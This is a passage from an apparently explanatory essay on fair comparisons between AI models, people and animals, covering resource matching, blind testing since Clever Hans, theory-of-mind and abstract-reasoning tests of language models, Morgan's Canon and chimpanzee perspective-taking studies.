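The human figures in the table are a demanding standard because they compare two halves of the participants in the same study. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new people. The new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. This gap is still clear, but smaller than the one in the table.

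R² would be 1 even if a model rated everyone 20 points more blameworthy than people did, or if its ratings were exactly reversed. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how much the distribution of a model's answers differed from the distribution of people's. Since a model's repeated answers hardly vary, they asked it to estimate how a group of people would respond. Human participants answered only for themselves, so this second measure partly tests how well a model can predict people's answers.

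The accuracy results count against the idea that the models diverged from people in these experiments because they were better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy figures, and on those people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few experiments that is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate. Gemini's answers were more human-like in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. These results can't show what happens on tasks where a model is far ahead of people.

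### Time, tools, attempts and money

A comparison between the right people and the right model can still go wrong if one side gets more to work with. The number of attempts is the easiest resource to overlook. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 34% chance of solving it within four tries and a 97% chance within 32. Real tries are not independent, because a model that lacks an idea tends to lack it every time. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times and concluded that many problems were out of reach of then-current models, even with repeated attempts.

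When a model gets several tries, someone has to recognise the successful one, as with the pooled human score. A model can do this itself by writing several solutions and submitting the one it grades highest. When AI models did well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compared this strategy to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution. A fair comparison would match the model with a group of students who do that, or give the model one attempt and match it with a single student.

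Time is hard to match because software can run in parallel. In one hour, a person does an hour of thinking, while a model may do a thousand hours of computation. Tools are easier to match. If the model can search the web and run code, the people should be able to as well, unless the claim is about working without those tools. Money is the one unit both sides share, and it suits claims about whether an employer should use a person or a model. But the price of a run leaves out the cost of training the model, much as a salary leaves out the cost of an education, and prices for the same quality of output change quickly.

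### Ten thousand agents and one problem

The most publicised mathematical result of September 2026 raises all these difficulties. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

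One way to look for a fair human counterpart is to convert the agents' work into years of human work. The answer depends almost entirely on the exchange rate:

| What counts as equal | Calculation | Human years |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 10,000 agents × 88 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year | 440 |
| Text written | 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words, typed at 40 words a minute | about 20,000 |
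| Money | $6.5 million ÷ an assumed $150,000 a year | about 43 |

OpenAI reported the 130 billion tokens. The $6.5 million is an estimate based on the work of the programmer Simon Willison, who calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The internal model's real cost is unknown, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The working-time figure is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the effort.

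A single mathematician given 88 hours is clearly the wrong comparison, and for most purposes the whole field is too. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question in the roughly 90 years since Jean Leray's work of 1934, but most of them were working on other things, and nobody coordinated them. They also produced much of what the agents needed. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had found a similar breakdown in simpler equations under a less well-behaved force. The 90 years therefore include time spent producing work that was already available to read when the agents' 88 hours began.

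The closest fair counterpart would be a large team of specialists who started on the same day with the same literature, computers and budget. They would also need the same guidance. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents to the problem when a related one was solved, and used software to pass useful ideas between groups. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen. The researchers also began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which would encourage any team to keep going.

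Nobody has run such a contest, and no one is likely to pay for it. How much that matters depends on the claim:

| Claim | Fair human counterpart | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system, directed by researchers, can solve a problem that people had not solved | Everything the field had achieved by that date | Yes, and no matching of resources is needed |
| Such a system is faster than a team of experts with the same starting point | A coordinated team with the same literature, tools and direction | Plausible but untested |
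| Such a system is cheaper than people | A research programme costing several million dollars | Unclear, since nobody knows what that sum would have bought |
| One agent is as good as one mathematician | One mathematician against one agent | No, because the agents worked as a group |

The last claim is the easiest to investigate. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That adds up to about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, which is within the range of an ordinary research project. Researchers could run one agent, then ten, then a hundred on the same problems, holding the total number of tokens constant, to measure how much of the success comes from the number of agents and how much from what each one can do.

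## Testing whether success has a simpler explanation

A subject can perceive a problem, understand the instructions and give the right answer without using the competence the test is meant to measure. To detect this, an experimenter needs a control version of the test, in which the suspected shortcut would produce a different answer. Controls of this kind showed that Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums, was not doing them.

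### What Pfungst changed

Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten in Germany, answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to add, read a clock and recognise playing cards. According to FutureLearn, a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist and a circus manager investigated him in 1904 and found no trickery. However, von Osten could still have been giving Hans the answers without knowing it.

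The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions of the questioning. The results below come from FutureLearn and Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020):

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone other than von Osten asked the questions | Hans still answered correctly |
| The questioner stood farther away than usual | Accuracy dropped |
| Hans could not see the questioner | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |
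| The questioner did not know the answer | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

Pfungst describes an elegant test in *Clever Hans*. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst repeated each test immediately, this time when the questioners knew the answer, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. The horse and the kind of sum were the same both times, so a lack of motivation or unusually hard sums can't explain the difference.

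Hans had been watching people for cues. According to Indiana Public Media, von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, which started the horse tapping, and straightened up when Hans reached the right number. Pfungst could not stop giving such cues even when he tried.

Researchers can control for this with blind testing, in which the person interacting with the subject does not know the right answer. A program that sends a model a fixed list of questions has much the same effect, because it can't react to a promising reply. People who grade written answers also should not know which ones came from a model, since knowing might make them more generous or stricter.

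### How an AI test can give away the answer

AI systems can pick up the answer from places other than a questioner's posture:

| Possible source of the success | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | The question, or one very like it, was in the training text | Write new items, and vary their structure as well as their details |
| Cues in the wording | The right answer is always "no", or always the place mentioned first | Include items where the cue points to a wrong answer |
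| Shortcuts in the data | The object that has to be removed is always the smallest | Include items where the shortcut and the intended rule give different results |
| Leading prompts | The tester asks "Are you sure?" only after a mistake | Fix every prompt in advance, and give people the same hints |

To rule out memory, a control has to change what happens in a story, not just the names and places. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for answering a question by combining the answers to similar ones. A model that does this could solve a new story about a moved violin because it was trained on many stories about moved marbles.

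When a model's training data are public, researchers can search them for the test items. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and found none of its 12 scenarios. Most companies don't publish their training data, and newly written items may not stay new for long. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn of "training away", where a company keeps updating a model with test items that researchers have tried on it. The model then looks more capable, even though it solves such problems the same way as before.

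A prompt can be leading without containing the answer. In the economic games of Sohail and colleagues, asking GPT-4.1 to predict the opponent's move was enough to raise its performance from well below people's to about the same level.

### Stories about false beliefs

Researchers have argued most about simpler explanations in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. The standard test is a false-belief story like the one about the moved book. In the best-known version, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away.

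Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, first released in 2023, reported that language models could solve such problems. For the final version, published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions of the story right, including some where the character knew the truth. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that either the models had developed theory of mind or the tests don't measure it.

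In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman (not the Ullman of the picture-fragment study) responded to the first version by altering its stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so Sam should believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. In another variation, a trusted friend tells Sam what is in the bag.

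*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Ullman based the eight altered scenarios on two of Kosinski's tasks. Eight scenarios are enough to show that GPT-3.5 did not reliably follow what a character could see, but too few to estimate how often it failed. The results also come from an older model than GPT-4, which scored 75%. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. This is reasonable if the claim is that a model can handle any such story, but by the same standard a person who misreads one story would lack theory of mind.

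### The same alterations, given to people

Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption on 757 people, who each answered one item. The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of them.

People also failed the altered stories, which rules out the simplest argument based on them, that anyone with theory of mind would pass. But people and models may have failed for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues suggest that both may have stuck to the familiar script, or may not have considered what follows from a container being transparent. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that an altered story may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. For example, a reader could understand beliefs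 and still fail by overlooking the word "transparent".

The main part of the study compared 250 people, about 50 for each of five tests, with three models. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats:

| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Both nearly perfect | Both nearly perfect | Both nearly perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
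| Hints, such as indirect requests | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories, with lies and misunderstandings | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

All the tests except the irony test were already public, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the published ones, so it probably had not memorised the specific stories.

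Oddly, the weakest model overall did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked which was *more likely*, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, so its low score had come from not committing to an answer.

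LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. The right answer to the key question was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions. In one, the speaker seemed not to know the important fact. In another, the speaker seemed to know it, and the third gave no indication either way. They tested 900 more people as well as the models. LLaMA2-70B's answers about what the speaker knew did not differ significantly between the last two versions. Its answers to another question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, were even more revealing:

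| Answered that someone had | Speaker seemed not to know | No indication | Speaker seemed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third columns show that LLaMA2-70B gave the same answer whatever the story said, even though it looks better than people in the first column. GPT-4's answers changed with the story in much the same way as people's.

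### Whether current models still fail

The models in those studies are now several generations old. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5. They wrote new tasks based on the same kinds of alteration because Ullman's stories might by then have been in the training data. Models trained to reason before answering were consistently more robust, which the researchers attribute to their being better at finding the right solution. The researchers doubt that the models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

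Small alterations like Ullman's are therefore no longer good evidence that leading models lack theory of mind. Models kept failing on more complicated stories for longer. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which GPT-4o got 9% of the stories right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. A program varied who entered, left, spoke and moved things, and searched for stories that were hard for models. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting score can't be fairly compared with an ordinary human average. Choosing picture fragments at the point where people fail biased a comparison in the same way. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

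Subjects can also succeed when they have to act on their understanding. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested both models and people on false-belief tasks that required planning and action. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of attempts, people in about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 48% (not significantly different from people), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 34%. A model that could only complete familiar stories would be unlikely to outperform people on these tasks.

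Most studies lack such a comparison. The 2025 review found that only 17 of the studies it covered (34.7%) had tested people on the same task.

Models have another advantage over infants and apes because they have read about the experiments. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts a violin in one of four containers and her sister moves it while Alice is out. GPT-5 had to predict how people would answer. It expected 80–85% to choose the original container, but 59–71% did. In 46–62% of its reasoning texts, it mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80–90% chose the original container. Those studies usually used two containers. Using four changed the human result, which revealed that GPT-5 was relying on its knowledge of the literature.

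### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a simpler explanation in a model's internal activity. Sahin and colleagues did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They studied its attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied a head's output from one story into a closely matched one and measured how much this shifted the model's answer.

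One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched reality. A later group retrieved the location to give as the answer. Sahin and colleagues then tried two tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, someone takes a photograph, which goes out of date when the scene changes. In the other, Python code copies a list and then changes the original, leaving the copy as it was.

Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Across the model's 1,920 heads, effects on the belief task correlated at 0.76 with effects on the photograph task and at 0.87 with effects on the code task. The researchers also added the signal that marked a photograph as out of date to the corresponding heads during belief stories. It shifted the answers about as strongly as the signal from belief stories did.

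This is evidence against the explanation that the model has only memorised stories like Sally's, since Python code has no characters or plot. It also counts against the idea that the model relies entirely on machinery specialised for minds. Much of its success seems to come from a general ability to detect that a record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some belief-specific processing, and larger models may work differently.

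Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on whether the claim is about scores or the process that produces them. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, but we would learn nothing from this about how chimpanzees or people pass.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In some tests, a subject can state the rule it used, which makes shortcuts easier to find. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach with ConceptARC, a set of 480 abstract grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

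The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 and since replaced. The models had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The human answers and rules came from an earlier study. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

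In one puzzle, several shapes overlapped like sheets of paper, and the solver had to find the one at the bottom. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Covered shapes have pieces missing, so the rule worked on every example and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were nearly whole and a shape above it were full of holes.

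With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear for the researchers to classify. Excluding these grids raises the figure from 7% to 9%. If all their rules had been unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 may well be smaller than 20 percentage points.

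A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the grids they examined followed the stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules reasonable evidence about how a model solved a puzzle, but they varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule stayed in the same group all three times in only 54–56% of cases.

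### Text and images mislead in opposite directions

People saw the puzzles as coloured pictures. In the text version, the models received a number for each colour, such as 8 for light blue. The numbers were meant to be arbitrary, but some of the models' rules used them, for example by picking the colour with the highest number. People could not have used such a rule because they never saw the numbers.

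The models also tried the puzzles as images. The table compares how often they produced the right grid with how often they stated the intended rule, whether or not their grid was right. The rule percentages for text follow from the study's published breakdown:

| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
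| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, so accuracy alone understated their grasp of the concepts. With text, accuracy overstated that grasp for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, an exception that the study's overall conclusion obscures. Claude found the intended rule about as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore make o3 look much better at grasping the concepts than Claude.

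The comparison with people is confounded because nobody gave people the text version. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have used number tricks if they had seen it. But the format can't explain everything. When o3 worked from images, as people did, 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules, though o3 may have misread the image in some of these cases.

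Replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" is a simple control for number tricks. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles, from which ConceptARC took its format. In two runs, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual number code, probably by training on such puzzles. But the symbols may also have been harder to read, because they may split into tokens less neatly than digits. Testing whether the model can copy out a grid of symbols would help separate these explanations.

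*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses memorisation with 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids, so a rule that works by coincidence is more likely to fail on at least one. The most accurate of the openly available models tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This suggests models often find a rule that works only for some grids. Getting all ten right is also a harsh standard, because someone who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would do it only 60% of the time. Without a human score on these puzzles, we can't tell how far short of people the models fall.

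### The case for methods from research on infants and animals

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should adopt the experimental habits of people who study infants and animals. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, an essay based on a talk at a major AI conference in December 2025, sets out six principles, and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) makes the same case in an interview. Mitchell says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate how the subject reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures, including experiments that don't support their hypothesis. Mitchell considers testing rival explanations perhaps the most important principle, and the one that AI researchers most neglect.

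The essay's main example is a dispute about infants. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Infants then usually reached for the helper, which suggested that they prefer kind behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but not after being pushed down. When they made the climber bounce only after being pushed down, infants preferred the character that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both scenes, infants chose each character about equally often.

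The first team replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, a repeat of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The original study had included controls, such as one for a preference for upward movement, but none for bouncing, and a success is less convincing when researchers haven't tested a plausible simpler explanation.

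Researchers can run a new control on a model in hours, without recruiting infants, and can reuse the items on its successor. This helps answer the objection that AI changes too fast for arguments that last 17 years, since companies have often replaced a model by the time a control is published. A more serious limitation is that researchers designed these methods for subjects that can't read, whereas a model may have been trained on hundreds of papers about helpers and hinderers. Tests of models therefore need everything Mitchell recommends, plus a check on what the model could have learned about the experiment itself.

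### Finding a case that separates the explanations

A control is useful only if the explanations predict different answers. The popcorn story shows how to look for one. Suppose a model says that Sam expects chocolate. It may be keeping track of what Sam knows, or it may simply repeat the label. A third possibility, that it names what is really in the bag, would account for some mistakes:

| Story | Tracks Sam's belief | Repeats the label | Names the real contents |
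|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| The same, but the bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| The same opaque bag, but blue | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Opaque bag of popcorn labelled "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |

The last story cannot distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same answer. The first two stories can, but only when used together. The blue bag tests whether any small change disrupts the model, even one that should not affect the answer.

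The same approach works for other tests:

1. Write down the rival explanation precisely enough that someone else could use it to answer each item. "It's just pattern matching" doesn't predict anything, whereas "it repeats the label" does.
2. Find items where the rival and the competence predict different answers. Have someone who hasn't seen the model's results check the predictions.
3. Add equally large changes that should make no difference, like the blue bag.
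4. Write new items for the final test, and fix the prompts and the scoring before running it.
5. Give people and the model the same original and altered items in the same format. If many people fail an altered item, rewrite it or find out what else it demands.
6. Compare how much each side's score falls:

   extra fall = (model's original score − its altered score) − (people's original score − their altered score)

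If a model falls from 95% to 70% and people from 93% to 80%, the model's extra fall is 25 − 13 = 12 percentage points. Reporting only its 25-point fall would attribute to the model difficulties that people share.
7. Check which wrong answers the model gave. If it was repeating the label, its mistakes on the transparent bag should nearly all be "chocolate". A mixture of other answers suggests a different cause, which is the next rival explanation to write down and test.

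## Choosing between a lean and a rich interpretation

Sometimes a lean and a rich interpretation predict the same result on every test tried so far. If a chimpanzee leaves a banana alone while a stronger rival is facing it, the chimpanzee may know that the rival can see the banana, or it may have learned that rivals take whatever they face. For much of the twentieth century, comparative psychologists had a rule of choosing the lean interpretation in such cases. Critics argue that this rule causes errors of its own.

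### Morgan's Canon and its critics

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule known as Morgan's Canon in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced it. Morgan was reacting against collections of anecdotes about clever pets. His own fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and then need many more attempts to do it reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

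Later writers often treated the Canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan denied that simplicity is a sign that an explanation is true. Saying that a dog reasoned can seem simpler than tracing a long history of trial and error. In a later edition, Morgan added that the Canon does not rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

Morgan defended the Canon by arguing that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so an animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one, but an animal with the lower one may lack the higher. A given animal is therefore more likely to have the lower faculty than the higher one. But this doesn't show that the lower faculty produced a given action, since an animal with both could have used either.

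The main defence of Morgan's Canon today is that it guards against anthropomorphism. People readily see human thoughts in animals, the argument goes, so a rule that corrects for this should bring their conclusions closer to the truth. This works only if the correction is about as strong as the bias. A researcher who already distrusts rich interpretations and then applies the Canon will miss capacities that are there. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 2005 that a default in either direction is no substitute for evidence, writing that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Millière and Rathkopf apply this line to language models.

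Sober's point is easier to see in terms of probability:

odds of rich over lean after a result = odds before it × (probability of the result if rich is true ÷ probability of the result if lean is true)

If both interpretations give the result a probability of 0.8, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Anyone who then chooses the lean interpretation is relying entirely on what they believed before the experiment. If the predicted result of a new control has a probability of 0.8 under the rich interpretation and 0.2 under the lean one, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the rich one by four. So when a result doesn't favour either interpretation, a researcher should report that and say which result would. A default can still be a sensible way to decide what to do in the meantime, such as which explanation to test first.

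In the 1990s, the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite of anthropomorphism, meaning blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals or to our own animal-like ones. He argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to assume they do so for similar reasons, because otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

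Chimpanzees share an ancestor with humans, which is a good reason not to favour lean interpretations of their behaviour automatically. That reason doesn't apply to language models, which resemble people because they learned from text people wrote. Such training can reproduce the way people talk about reasoning, whether or not it also reproduces the reasoning.

Morgan's scale of higher and lower faculties is also hard to apply. *Animal Thought* (Danón, 2026) describes several lean theories that place different limits on animal minds. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that animals without language have only "proto-thoughts", which they cannot detach from what they are currently perceiving and doing. Ruth Millikan holds that many animals' mental states both describe the world and direct action, with no reasoning in between, yet can refer to things that are far away or in the future. Neither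 kind of mind is clearly lower, so a researcher can't use the Canon to choose between the two theories.

### What chimpanzees know about what others see

The longest-running dispute of this kind began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Early tests, such as Povinelli and Eddy's, mostly suggested that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. But in those tests the chimpanzees begged from a helpful human, and wild chimpanzees more often compete for food than are given it.

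Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello therefore made the task competitive in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which contained two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but the other lay behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate got a short head start, so it had to choose before seeing where the dominant was going. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the subordinates weren't simply drawn to food beside a barrier.

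In a second study, published in 2001, the dominant sometimes watched the experimenters hide the food and sometimes didn't. Subordinates were bolder when the dominant had not watched, or when another dominant that had seen nothing took its place.

But Povinelli and Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy found no such preference in 2002. Five years later, Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello repeated the test with the pieces of food farther apart and found the preference again. They suggested that in a cramped space, a dominant can easily reach both pieces, so the subordinate has little to gain from choosing well.

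Povinelli's deeper objection would apply even if every laboratory got the same result. A chimpanzee can observe a rival's posture, movements and surroundings, but not its mind. It would have to work out what the rival sees from those cues, and it could use the same cues to predict the rival's behaviour directly. The rule "avoid food that a dominant chimpanzee has faced" predicts the same choices as "avoid food that a dominant chimpanzee has seen".

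This shows that the experiments of 2000 and 2001 can't exclude a lean interpretation. It doesn't show that the lean interpretation is the better one, although each side has claimed that its own is simpler:

| Sense of "simpler" | Interpretation it favours |
|---|---|
| Fewer steps between the cue and the prediction | Lean, because the chimpanzee goes straight from the rival's posture to what the rival will do |
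| Fewer separate explanations across all the experiments | Rich, because one grasp of seeing could cover barriers, hiding and swapped rivals, while the lean account needs a rule for each |
| Fewer evolutionary changes | Rich, if people and chimpanzees inherited the capacity from a common ancestor |

Povinelli disputes the second row, because a chimpanzee that reasons about seeing still has to learn which cues indicate seeing. Simplicity aside, the lean account also has the weakness that no result could ever count against it if its supporters can add a new rule after each one.

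Researchers needed a case in which the visible cues are the same and only the other individual's view differs. Cecilia Heyes and Povinelli had both suggested versions of this test. The subject first tries out two pairs of goggles, or two barriers, and learns that one is opaque and the other see-through. Then it watches another individual use one of them. A subject that understands seeing could use its own experience to infer whether the other individual can see, whereas a rule about faces and postures wouldn't help.

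Researchers later combined this idea with a test of false beliefs. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where they looked. In one film, a person in an ape costume attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man returns and walks towards a point between the two haystacks.

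An ape that expects the man to act on what he believes should look first at the haystack where he last saw his attacker. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 did so. In a second film, with a hidden stone, 17 of 22 looked first where the man had last seen the stone. Random looking would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so the first film alone is weak evidence, and the second is stronger.

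One lean reply came from Heyes, who suggested in 2017 that the apes might be responding to the colours and movements in the films. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the man with a moving shape in the same colours, and the apes no longer looked at one place first. The other lean reply was that the apes might be using another behavioural rule, that people look for things where they last saw them.

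In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested that rule with two barriers that looked alike from a distance. Some apes learned up close that the barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule based only on the visible scene can't explain the difference.

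Povinelli has since argued that even this kind of test is inadequate, because the apes might have learned how behaviour changes behind that barrier without thinking about seeing. But the lean account now works only if apes apply a lesson about their own behaviour to a different species in a film, which makes it much less lean. Caution is still warranted about beliefs in particular, because apes have mostly failed tests in which they must choose a container, and several laboratories have failed to reproduce similar anticipatory looks in human toddlers. The evidence that chimpanzees track what others can see is considerably stronger than the evidence that they track false beliefs.

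### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

The dispute over analogies in language models has followed a similar course. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 often solved analogy problems better than the average of 57 university students. Some of the problems used strings of letters:

a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. The lean alternative was that GPT-3's training data had included the alphabet, and puzzles about it, many times.

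Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tried to separate the two with invented alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. If "u" and "b" trade places, the first line becomes a u c d → a u c e. The rule is the same, but text from the internet is of less help. They tested 136 people, two of whom failed attention checks, and three OpenAI models. These are the average scores over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

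| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| GPT-3 | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% |

People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one, a mistake very few people made. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

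Lewis and Mitchell took some care to make the comparison fair. People saw a worked example first, so the researchers also tried giving the models similar instructions and an example, but they kept a different prompt because it produced higher scores. They also checked whether the models understood the invented alphabets by asking which letter came next, and GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time.

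#### The counting reply

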